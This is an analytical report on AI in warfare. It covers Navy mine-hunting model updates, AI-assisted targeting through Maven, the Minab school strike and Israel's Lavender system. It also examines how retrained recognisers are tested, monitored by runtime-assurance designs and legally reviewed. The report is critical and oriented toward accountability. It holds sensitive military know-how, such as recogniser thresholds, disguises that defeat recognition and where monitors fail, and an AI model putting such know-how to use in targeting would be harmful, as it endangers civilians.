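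Part of the gain came from a change in how the Navy distributes new models, which it can now send to a vehicle when it surfaces, without lifting the vehicle out of the water. DIU officials also told Bloomberg that the recognition software had halved seabed search time, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter.

All these figures come from officials who ran the project or from a company that sells the software, and the 97% comes from an exercise. None of the figures measures how many mines the updated recognisers missed or how often they reported a rock as a mine. A navy could update its models every week and still miss mines. To show that faster updates make the sea safer, the Navy would have to publish detection and false-alarm rates for the old and new versions over the same seabed.

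The project has grown all the same, and by April 2025 it was expanding beyond mines, as Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported. A year later, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, says that robots trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week rather than a year. His example is hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. The week would presumably begin only once the Navy had usable images of Iranian mines, and getting those images in a new minefield may be slow and dangerous.

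The learning happened on shore, where people used recordings gathered by the vehicles to train the next version. Eli Ford, the Navy commander who helped to run the project, described the need to update the vehicles' software when they came back, based on "what they just learned". Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* says that operators should be able to push corrections as the system operates, rather than send information to a laboratory and wait for developers to train a new model, but the Military Times article says only that the Navy can monitor the models in the field, identify failures and push corrections.

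### Whether any fielded weapon learns in situ

No fielded weapon is publicly known to learn while in use. The Ukrainian data platforms serve companies that train models away from the front, and the published evidence on the V2U and the Molniya shows no sign of training in flight. AMMO comes closest to continuous learning, but its vehicles are not weapons and people still retrain their software between missions.

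One-way drones have little to gain from learning during a mission. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link through which a person could correct a wrong label, and the explosion would have destroyed anything it learned on the way. A mine-hunting robot comes back and could in principle keep what it has learned. But the Navy can send it a tested update whenever it surfaces, which can also draw on data recorded by other vehicles.

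Armed forces keep most of their software secret, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that no such weapon exists. The boundary is also less sharp than the definition suggests, because some civilian tracking programs update their record of an object's appearance from frame to frame in a video. A homing drone that did the same would be learning in a narrow sense, but it would forget the object after the flight and would not have learned to recognise a new kind of target. Showing broader learning would require finding code that retrains the recogniser during operation, or comparing a recovered drone's learned parameters with those it had at launch, and investigators have reported neither.

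## Field evidence from AI-assisted targeting centres

Targeting software in a headquarters finds possible targets, helps to put them in order and matches them with weapons. It does not fire anything, and a person approves or rejects each attack, so it is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. It can still weaken human control by increasing the number of cases waiting for approval. A reviewer who has twenty seconds for a target instead of an hour has hardly any time to look for reasons not to attack it and can do little except agree, so approval may become a formality even though the written procedure stays the same.

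### How a target moves through Maven

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, and the American data company Palantir is its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how an army corps developed it. Taken together, the two accounts give these steps:

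1. Drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents feed one shared map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. Trained recognisers search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. Staff remove anything they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest by priority.
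4. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. A request for approval goes up the chain of command. After the strike, analysts examine the damage and can store their assessment in the same system.

It is unclear how much of the third step is now done by software. CSIS describes a ranking of weapons. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that Claude, a large language model built into Maven, ranks targets too. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Ranking weapons affects how an attack happens, while ranking targets affects which cases a commander sees first. On a busy day, the commander may never reach the bottom of the list.

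### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven and helped shape it. She reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell used in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in American history.

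A hundredfold saving in staff is remarkable, but the study gives no speeds or error rates to show what "matched" means. Probasco was studying how the Army got the software built, and she deliberately left out details of a system still in use. The study also compares exercises, which ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, with a real war. There may be little reason to count wrong labels in an exercise, since they kill nobody.

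According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as "1,000 tactical decisions an hour". The figure is a goal rather than a measured rate, and it includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it does not mean 1,000 attacks.

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so 1,000 decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. A commander who had to approve each one personally would have only that long. If *n* reviewers share the work and *k* of them must look at each case,

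time per case = 3.6 × *n*/*k* seconds

| Reviewers | One person checks each case | Two people check each case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 s | 36 s |
| 50 | 180 s | 90 s |

These are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers do nothing else and that no queue forms. If reviewers keep a fifth of their time free for busy periods, 72 seconds falls to 58 and 180 falls to 144.

Twenty people could therefore easily handle the 30-second reviews in the earlier window model. If each case instead needed a ten-minute check, such as comparing new satellite pictures of a building with old ones, reviewing 1,000 cases an hour would take 167 people.

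The average can also understate how long reviewers spend on hard cases. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 cases are obvious mistakes, such as tractors labelled as tanks, and reviewers dismiss each in ten seconds. In an hour, twenty reviewers would then have almost 21 minutes for each of the other 50. A thousand decisions an hour could therefore be quite careful or reckless, depending on how many of the cases are hard.

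The reviewers' workload also depends on the recogniser's accuracy. Livingstone puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%. If that were the share of correct labels among the cases reaching reviewers, they would have to catch 400 errors an hour. Soldiers in the exercises overruled the software at times. They noticed that changing weather had made a recogniser less accurate, worked with its developers to improve it, and sometimes switched algorithms off. But they had engineers beside them and a 90-day development cycle. A headquarters on its first night of war may have less opportunity to investigate a doubtful label.

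### The opening of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in under a week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the total had passed 5,500 by 11 March.

That day Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (quoted in a later CSET study). He added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In April he told reporters, "Humans are always in the loop" (Lokmat Times, 2026). These last two statements are about who held the authority to attack, not how long anyone spent on a target or how often they turned one down.

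The pace of the strikes does not show whether people rushed the target reviews either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but if 20 people had shared the reviews evenly around the clock, each target would have had about 29 minutes of one person's attention. Planners also prepare many fixed targets before a war starts, so any rush is more likely to appear in records from the days before the attack.

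CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's statement that the campaign was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American forces planned without Maven. The tenfold figure might make sense as targets per planner, but CSIS does not define it that way.

Little is documented about AI's part in choosing targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that Maven combined intelligence on enemy positions, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and generated courses of action. His description covers the shared map and the pairing of targets with weapons. Accounts of how targets were selected conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the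 first day, which goes well beyond the New York Times account. The figure is also suspiciously close to the number of targets that American forces hit that day. Nobody has published a list showing which of those targets software proposed and which came from older files. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over the model's terms of use.

### The school in Minab

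On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article republished by The Straits Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to the American television station KEYT.

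The Iranian school was on an American target list, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March 2026 (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*). The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the explanation of how the school got on the list comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* retells their account.

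The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 American analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

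NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery from 2019 should have shown the football pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported, or nobody may have recognised what was in it.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays officials' account that AI played a part in the strike. They said some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but they did much of this work in minutes before the attack on Iran. The government's order for an overwhelming assault had also shortened the time available. The Pentagon had cut the teams that study where civilians live and work, and no member of those teams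 reviewed the Minab site.

Staff made an error of omission if they took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. The officials' account suggests that they did, but does not prove it. Establishing what individual reviewers believed would require interviews or screen records.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. A specialist comparing older and newer pictures could have spotted the new walls, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label.

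The wrong label predated the campaign by years, and staff working on paper from the same database could have attacked the same building. The case against AI is therefore that people skipped or shortened a check because they trusted the software, or because its speed let commanders demand more targets in less time. Investigators reportedly found that over-reliance on AI "contributed" to the strike. NDTV's headline overstates this finding by saying an "AI kill chain" was "behind" the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* has a similar title, but its text notes that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

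The full report might clarify this. KEYT reported in July that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay on failures going back years. By October, according to The Straits Times, advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

Legal criticism does not depend on AI's exact role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that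 the strike could not be "a blameless mistake", because the law requires all feasible precautions. By that standard, an armed force is responsible for failing to make feasible checks, whatever software it used.

Other American strikes killed civilians, including one on a wedding that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September. Central Command used AI throughout the campaign, but that is not evidence that AI caused those deaths.

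### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most specific published claim about review times comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that used information about known militants to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The length of the list depended on where officers set the cut-off. At its longest, it held as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham.

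In Abraham's account, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked a name. One officer, who described the human role as a "rubber stamp", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

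If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male could catch women listed by mistake, but not men. One source also told Abraham that some civil defence workers were labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data. Software trained on those labels would tend to mark similar people as operatives too.

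The time saved was large. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, which 20 officers could finish in a little over ten. At 20 minutes a name, the same officers would need 77 eight-hour days. (The army did not have to approve an attack on everyone listed, so this is a measure of the pressure and not a reconstruction of the work.)

People also set policies that made each error deadlier. According to The Conversation, +972 reported that another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a listed person returned home, often to their family. A commander who attacks people at home endangers their relatives and neighbours even when the software has identified the right person.

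In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of the disagreement is about words, since a database that scores people could fit either description. The rest is about conduct, and both accounts could be partly true. A directive may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are substantial evidence that this happened in some units, and their agreement makes simple invention unlikely. But the officers are anonymous, they chose to speak to a critical magazine, and their accounts can't establish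 how common the practice was.

A New York Times investigation in December 2024 also found that safeguards had weakened. It reported that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, and that the military had used flawed methods to find targets and estimate civilian casualties. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces acted lawfully. A permissive rule on casualties would have led to many deaths with or without Lavender, so it is difficult to say how many resulted from the software.

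### What the saved time is for

Defenders of these systems argue that they improve judgement by giving decision-makers better information. Stanley has said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which wasted time and invited copying errors. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a case that takes an hour includes less than two minutes of analysis, so if software did all the collecting, an analyst could finish the case in two minutes and still think about it for as long as before.

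Cukor's estimate is only a recollection, but it suggests that a faster process need not be more careless. It also shows how much the result depends on the commander, who could equally give the analyst the whole hour to think. Accounts of the preparations for Iran suggest that the military used the time to produce more targets more quickly.

CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but it gives no measurements of either. The laboratory findings on over-reliance are a reason to doubt this claim.

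The defenders' argument about missed warnings is more persuasive. The analysts' notes on Minab existed in 2019, and a system that searched every relevant database could have shown them to the people preparing the strike. After the attack, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many false alarms they had raised. CSET's later study, on ammunition supply and air sortie planning, concludes that the main obstacle to such software is access to data, much of which is kept in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. The problem at Minab was similar, and faster recognition software would not have solved it.

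Defenders also point to the military lawyers who take part in American targeting. A lawyer can object that an attack would harm too many civilians or that a target has no military value. But if the file wrongly identifies a school as a naval base, the lawyer will assess the attack as one on a naval base. Legal review helps against this kind of error only if the lawyer has time to question the facts, or if someone else has already checked them. If 20 reviewers handle 1,000 cases an hour, each has 72 seconds per case. Having a lawyer also review every case, without adding staff, would cut the time available to each person to 36 seconds.

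The useful comparison is between the errors that staff make with the software and those that similar staff would make without it, at the same pace and at a slower one. Critics sometimes compare AI-assisted targeting instead with an ideal in which careful people examine every target, but people misjudge targets too, as the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg did when they decided to fire on the wrong aircraft. A system could halve the error rate and still kill more civilians if it tripled the number of attacks. For example, if the rate fell from two wrong targets per 100 attacks to one while the number of attacks rose from 1,000 to 3,000, errors would rise from 20 to 30.

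### The records that would settle it

Armed forces could resolve much of this dispute with three kinds of records.

Review times would show whether people had a real chance to object. The logs should record the time for each review, because a few long meetings can raise the average and hide hundreds of approvals that took seconds. They should also record whether the reviewer opened the underlying pictures or reports, and how many other cases were waiting. If reviews get shorter whenever the queue gets longer, reviewers are keeping up by checking less.

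Rejection rates would show whether reviewers used that chance, but only alongside an independent estimate of the software's accuracy. Suppose 60% of the targets that reach reviewers are valid, in line with Livingstone's figure. Reviewers who approve 95% of them must be approving at least 35 invalid targets in every 100. If earlier checks have raised the valid share to 99%, the same approval rate would not be worrying. On Abraham's figures, competent reviewers of Lavender's list should have rejected roughly one name in ten. Planting known mistakes in exercises would measure how often reviewers catch errors before those errors cause harm, and the same test would suit the Air Force's planning trials.

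Outcomes are the hardest data to collect because someone has to find out who was in the building, even after strikes that nobody complained about, and check whether rejected targets were genuine threats. A 2024 New York Times investigation found that the Israeli military had routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes in Gaza. The Pentagon has mostly dismantled an office that worked on reducing civilian harm and has reassigned people who investigated it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

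The first two kinds of records may already exist. Requests for approval pass through Maven digitally, and it can also store damage assessments. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report, which might explain how one wrong target got past the reviewers. Finding out how many wrong targets the reviewers stopped would require the logs.

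## Testing and legal review of weapons whose software keeps changing

Even complete logs from a targeting centre would describe only the software versions running at the time, and weapon tests and legal approvals have the same limitation. An armed force that retrains a recogniser every few weeks has to decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies to each new version, and has far less time to gather new evidence than it had for the first.

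### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a recogniser goes through 300 trials without once mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank. Its error rate could still be above zero. If it errs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers commonly rule out any error rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

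(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For 300 clean trials it gives 3/300, so the tests support only the claim that the error rate is below 1%. A recogniser that errs once in 200 cases would pass the same test 22% of the time.

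Stricter claims require many more trials. Establishing even the illustrative Patriot classifier's rate of one error in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without an error, or six years at 20 trials per working day. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The formula assumes independent trials. If the 300 trials consist of ten passes over each of 30 vehicles on the same afternoon, and the recogniser always gives the same vehicle the same label, testers have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10%.

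It also assumes the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Suppose a recogniser makes an error on one in 1,000 uncovered vehicles but on one in five vehicles under netting. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials with uncovered vehicles without an error. If a quarter of the vehicles at the front are under nets, its error rate there is about 5%, although nobody has changed the software.

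Weather, terrain, background traffic and enemy action can combine in billions or trillions of ways, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Simulators can run through enormous numbers of these combinations, but passing every simulated test is little evidence of how a system will handle anything the simulator leaves out. Realistic trials provide better evidence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a system against its contract, from operational testing, in which representative users try to carry out a mission in the planned environment. But an opponent can fight outside the planned environment, and will look for conditions in which the recogniser fails.

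### How much evidence survives retraining

The 300 trials tested one set of learned numbers, and retraining produces another. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns testers that even retraining on identical data can produce a different model. A Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems (2025) adds that it is hard to generalise from particular tests because the systems change often and some models are sensitive to small differences in input.

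Some of the old evidence can still carry over. The new version can err only where the old one also erred or where the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases in which the versions disagree

Testers can measure disagreement cheaply by running both versions on recorded images. If the two versions agree on all of 3,000 images, the 3/*n* rule puts disagreement below 0.1%, and the new version's error rate is below about 1.1%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the two hold together with at least 90% confidence. The recordings must represent the same conditions as the original trials.

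A useful update will change some of the old version's answers. If the two versions disagree on 5% of the images, the inequality limits the error rate only to about 6%, even if every change is an improvement, so people have to check the changes. Five per cent of 3,000 images is 150, which one person can check in 75 minutes at 30 seconds each. If none of the 150 is a new mistake, new mistakes are probably below 0.1% of cases, and the limit of about 1.1% applies again.

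This is a form of regression testing, in which engineers rerun old test cases on a new version to check whether anything that used to work now fails. It is good at catching the new errors that Bansal and colleagues found in retrained models. It cannot detect failures on anything missing from the library of cases. For example, a library recorded before the enemy adopted a new disguise contains neither the disguise nor the civilian objects that resemble it.

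Reusing the library also makes it less informative. Suppose engineers test 20 candidate versions on the same 300 cases, and each version has a true error rate of 1%, with unrelated errors. Each has only a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one makes none is 63%. If the engineers release that version, its clean record is mostly luck. The manual therefore requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the method used in the dogfighting programs, because the procedures for testing it are not mature enough.

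After a weapon's first operational tests, US Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of any changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new operating state, or mode, needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between modes may require repeating operational tests of the whole system. The provisions on modes are hard to apply to a retrained recogniser. The weapon may still have just two modes, searching and attacking, with the same rule for moving between them, while the update changes which vehicles trigger the move. The general requirement to test changes covers this case, but officials must decide how much testing is appropriate.

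### Releasing a new version

Engineers can at least make sure that the weapon runs the same software version they tested. They freeze the model and use version control to record which data, code and settings produced it. A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, lets a crew confirm before launch that the file on the weapon matches the approved one. After an accident, investigators can load the same version and replay the recorded sensor data through it.

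A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Suppose a new version makes a serious error on one mission in 20. If an armed force loads it onto 500 drones at once and each flies one mission, it should expect 25 serious errors. If it starts with ten drones and stops at the first error, it has a 95% chance of finding the fault within 60 missions. But even one serious error could be an attack on a bus, so a safer first stage is to have the new version label what the sensors pick up while the old version, or a person, keeps control. This works for reconnaissance drones and robots that return with their recordings, but not for one-way drones without a radio link.

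Rollback means reloading the previous version when the new one proves faulty. It may take only minutes if the weapon is within reach and someone has noticed the fault. It cannot undo an attack, and the old version will still have the weakness that prompted the update. The X-62A team could change its software overnight partly because a safety pilot was on board for the next flight, a safeguard that a small attack drone lacks.

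### A monitor that does not need to understand the network

Runtime assurance protects against some faults that testing and review miss. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design with a complex controller, a simpler backup and a monitor that switches to the backup when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. In the automatic system that keeps fighters from hitting the ground, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

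Take a drone that must stay at least 300 metres above the ground while a trained network flies it. The monitor cannot wait until 300 metres, because a descending aircraft needs height to recover. If it is descending at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to begin the recovery and can then accelerate upwards at *a*, the monitor must take over at

height = 300 + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

For a descent of 100 metres a second, a delay of half a second and an upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the terms are 300 + 50 + 250, or 600 metres. If the monitor intervened only at 300 metres, the drone would need another 300 metres to stop descending and would reach the ground. At 50 metres a second, the monitor can intervene as late as about 388 metres. A real monitor would add a margin for errors in the measured height.

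This calculation doesn't depend on why the network chose to dive, so engineers can retrain the network every night and the monitor will still work as long as the drone and the recovery manoeuvre stay the same. But a change in the aircraft can invalidate the monitor. If a heavier load halves the upward acceleration, for example, the recovery uses 550 metres, and a drone that began it at 600 metres ends up only 50 metres above the ground.

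The monitor and the backup are easier to verify because they are simple. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one derived from the older 747. Some designs don't require engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In the paper's simulations, the checks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, although the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

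The same approach works for limits on speed, separation, area and time, which instruments can measure without the recogniser. However, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended safely.

Wrong target identification is much harder to catch. An altimeter can show that a drone is too low, but no comparable instrument shows that a "truck" is really a bus. Telling them apart is the recogniser's own task, so a monitor that could do it reliably would be a better recogniser. A second recogniser can help if it makes different mistakes. If each mistakes one bus in 100 for a military truck and their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same bus in one case in 10,000. But if they trained on similar footage and half of each one's errors involve the same buses, that rises to about one in 200.

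A monitor can still enforce indirect limits, such as blocking attacks near schools marked on a stored map or when the recogniser's confidence is low. But a map based on the database that listed the site of the school in Minab as a military facility would not have protected that school. A recogniser can also assign high confidence to a wrong identification when an object is unlike anything in its training data. Holding fire is not always safe either, especially for a ship under missile attack.

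### What an Article 36 review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), the reviewer first checks whether the article applies, then whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, and finally whether a general rule does. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

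More than 170 states are bound by the Protocol, but fewer than 20 were known to carry out such reviews, according to a 2019 count cited by Buchan. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its lawyers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. Buchan would also review software such as Lavender as a means of warfare, because it informs targeting even when people make the final decision. American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so some decision-support software may fall outside them.

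For most weapons, the duty to tell combatants from civilians falls on the person who uses them. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that task, so the reviewer needs to know how well it performs and in what conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist that tells commanders when to use it. Retraining could make the checklist wrong. A new version might do better at high speed and worse in fog, and a commander following the old list would then send it out in weather where it now performs poorly.

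Buchan considers a modified weapon new if the change is material. Altering defensive software so that it attacks an enemy's networks is a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel is not. Similarly, under the US Army's rule, the original legal opinion no longer holds if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. Neither test settles what to do when a weapon's recognition software is retrained, because the weapon may still be meant to find tanks but attack different objects. Before the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* urged it to define how its senior officials' review should handle retraining. Approval relies on evidence about what the weapon attacks and how often it errs, so a change that undermines that evidence should count as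 material even if the weapon's stated purpose stays the same.

### When the weapon changes itself

When a weapon learns in the field, there is no point at which someone could submit a new version for review. In a post after a 2018 workshop, the ICRC argued that if a weapon changes how it functions after activation, the earlier review "would become invalid upon its deployment".

Buchan argues that an AI weapon needs a new legal review only when it changes materially. He therefore rejects the view, held by Australia and some scholars, that lawyers must review such weapons continuously throughout their service. But his test works only if somebody notices the change, and he recognises that a learning weapon may develop unlawful behaviour that testing did not reveal. If technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer that the weapon is predictable, Buchan would limit it to defence, to stable surroundings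 or to use under direct human control, and the reviewer might have to reject it altogether.

Another proposal, which has gained support among lawyers, is to repeat the review at intervals after deployment. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, so a review that covers only what the weapon has already learned comes too late. Each review would have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next one. Designers would then have to restrict the learning enough for reviewers to predict it.

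The restriction could depend on legal risk. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle does the same task more efficiently. If it learns to fire closer to civilians than the reviewers assumed, it needs a new review, even if it hits more often. But the two kinds of change can overlap, because a change in aim also changes where the misses land.

The workload is another obstacle. Two hundred drones that learn separately may become 200 different weapons. If reviewing each one takes two hours a week, the fleet needs 400 hours of review a week, or ten full-time reviewers, who would also need access to the drones during a war. Automated reports of what each drone has learned could reduce the work, but reviewers would depend on the software to flag which of its own changes mattered.

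### Tyres on tanks

Retraining raises a more immediate problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, argue that armed forces may have to update target-recognition software within hours. They describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them as military targets.

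The original fault is mainly a military problem, because missing tanks harms no civilians directly. The repair carries more legal risk. Suppose the recogniser gives a tank covered in tyres a 0.4 probability of being a tank, and the weapon attacks only at 0.9 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let the weapon attack these tanks again within minutes, but it would also attack anything else that scores 0.4 or higher, perhaps including tractors.

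Retraining is better, though it can go wrong in a similar way. If engineers add 500 pictures of tanks with tyres and no pictures of other things with tyres, the network may learn to treat tyres as evidence of a tank. It could then mistake a lorry delivering tyres for a tank. The old regression library would probably not reveal this, because nobody had a reason to include many such lorries. Engineers need to add pictures of civilian vehicles carrying tyres to the training data and keep a separate set of them for testing. Three hundred correct results on that set, with no errors, would support an error rate below 1% for such vehicles.

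Much of this could happen quickly. Labelling 500 pictures at ten seconds each takes less than an hour and a half, and software can run the old library automatically. Finding enough pictures may take longer, since someone first has to realise that the weapon is missing tanks. Staged photographs would help if they resemble what the drone sees at the front.

Legal review could then become the slowest step. If the enemy changes its disguise every ten days and the technical work takes two, the recogniser is up to date 80% of the time, by the formula used for Ukraine's drones. If a central legal office took five more days to respond, that would fall to 30%. McKee and Colclough think the Army's centralised process cannot keep up with such changes. They suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, giving commands in the theatre of war authority over some categories, or creating a faster central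 board with software to sort the requests.

Moving the decision closer to the front saves time but may weaken the review. Buchan doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field will always have the technical knowledge to assess an AI weapon, or the expertise to apply every relevant branch of international law. A unit lawyer who receives the tyre update can confirm that the engineers ran the required tests, but may not notice that the tests left out the lorries.

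### Three ways to approve change

An armed force could require a **full legal review of every update**. This gives lawyers the most direct control over retraining but delays updates. If 50 systems each receive an update every two weeks, the legal office has 1,300 reviews a year, or about five every working day. Reviewers under that pressure may approve updates after a glance, as reportedly happened with Lavender's targets. The record would then show a review even though nobody had seriously examined the change, which is a legal weakness. The requirement also could not be applied to in-situ learning, which produces no separate updates to review.

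A **pre-approved range of change** would move most of the legal work to an earlier date. McKee and Colclough suggest one version, in which a central office reviews the base system and lawyers in the theatre review modifications. For the anti-tank weapon, the range might look like this:

| Proposed change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Add a new disguise for tanks | Theatre lawyers, once the update passes agreed tests |
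| Correct a civilian vehicle that the recogniser takes for a tank | Theatre lawyers, once the update passes agreed tests |
| Lower the probability needed for an attack | Full review |
| Add missile-carrying lorries as a target | Full review |
| Use the weapon in towns after approval for open country | Full review |

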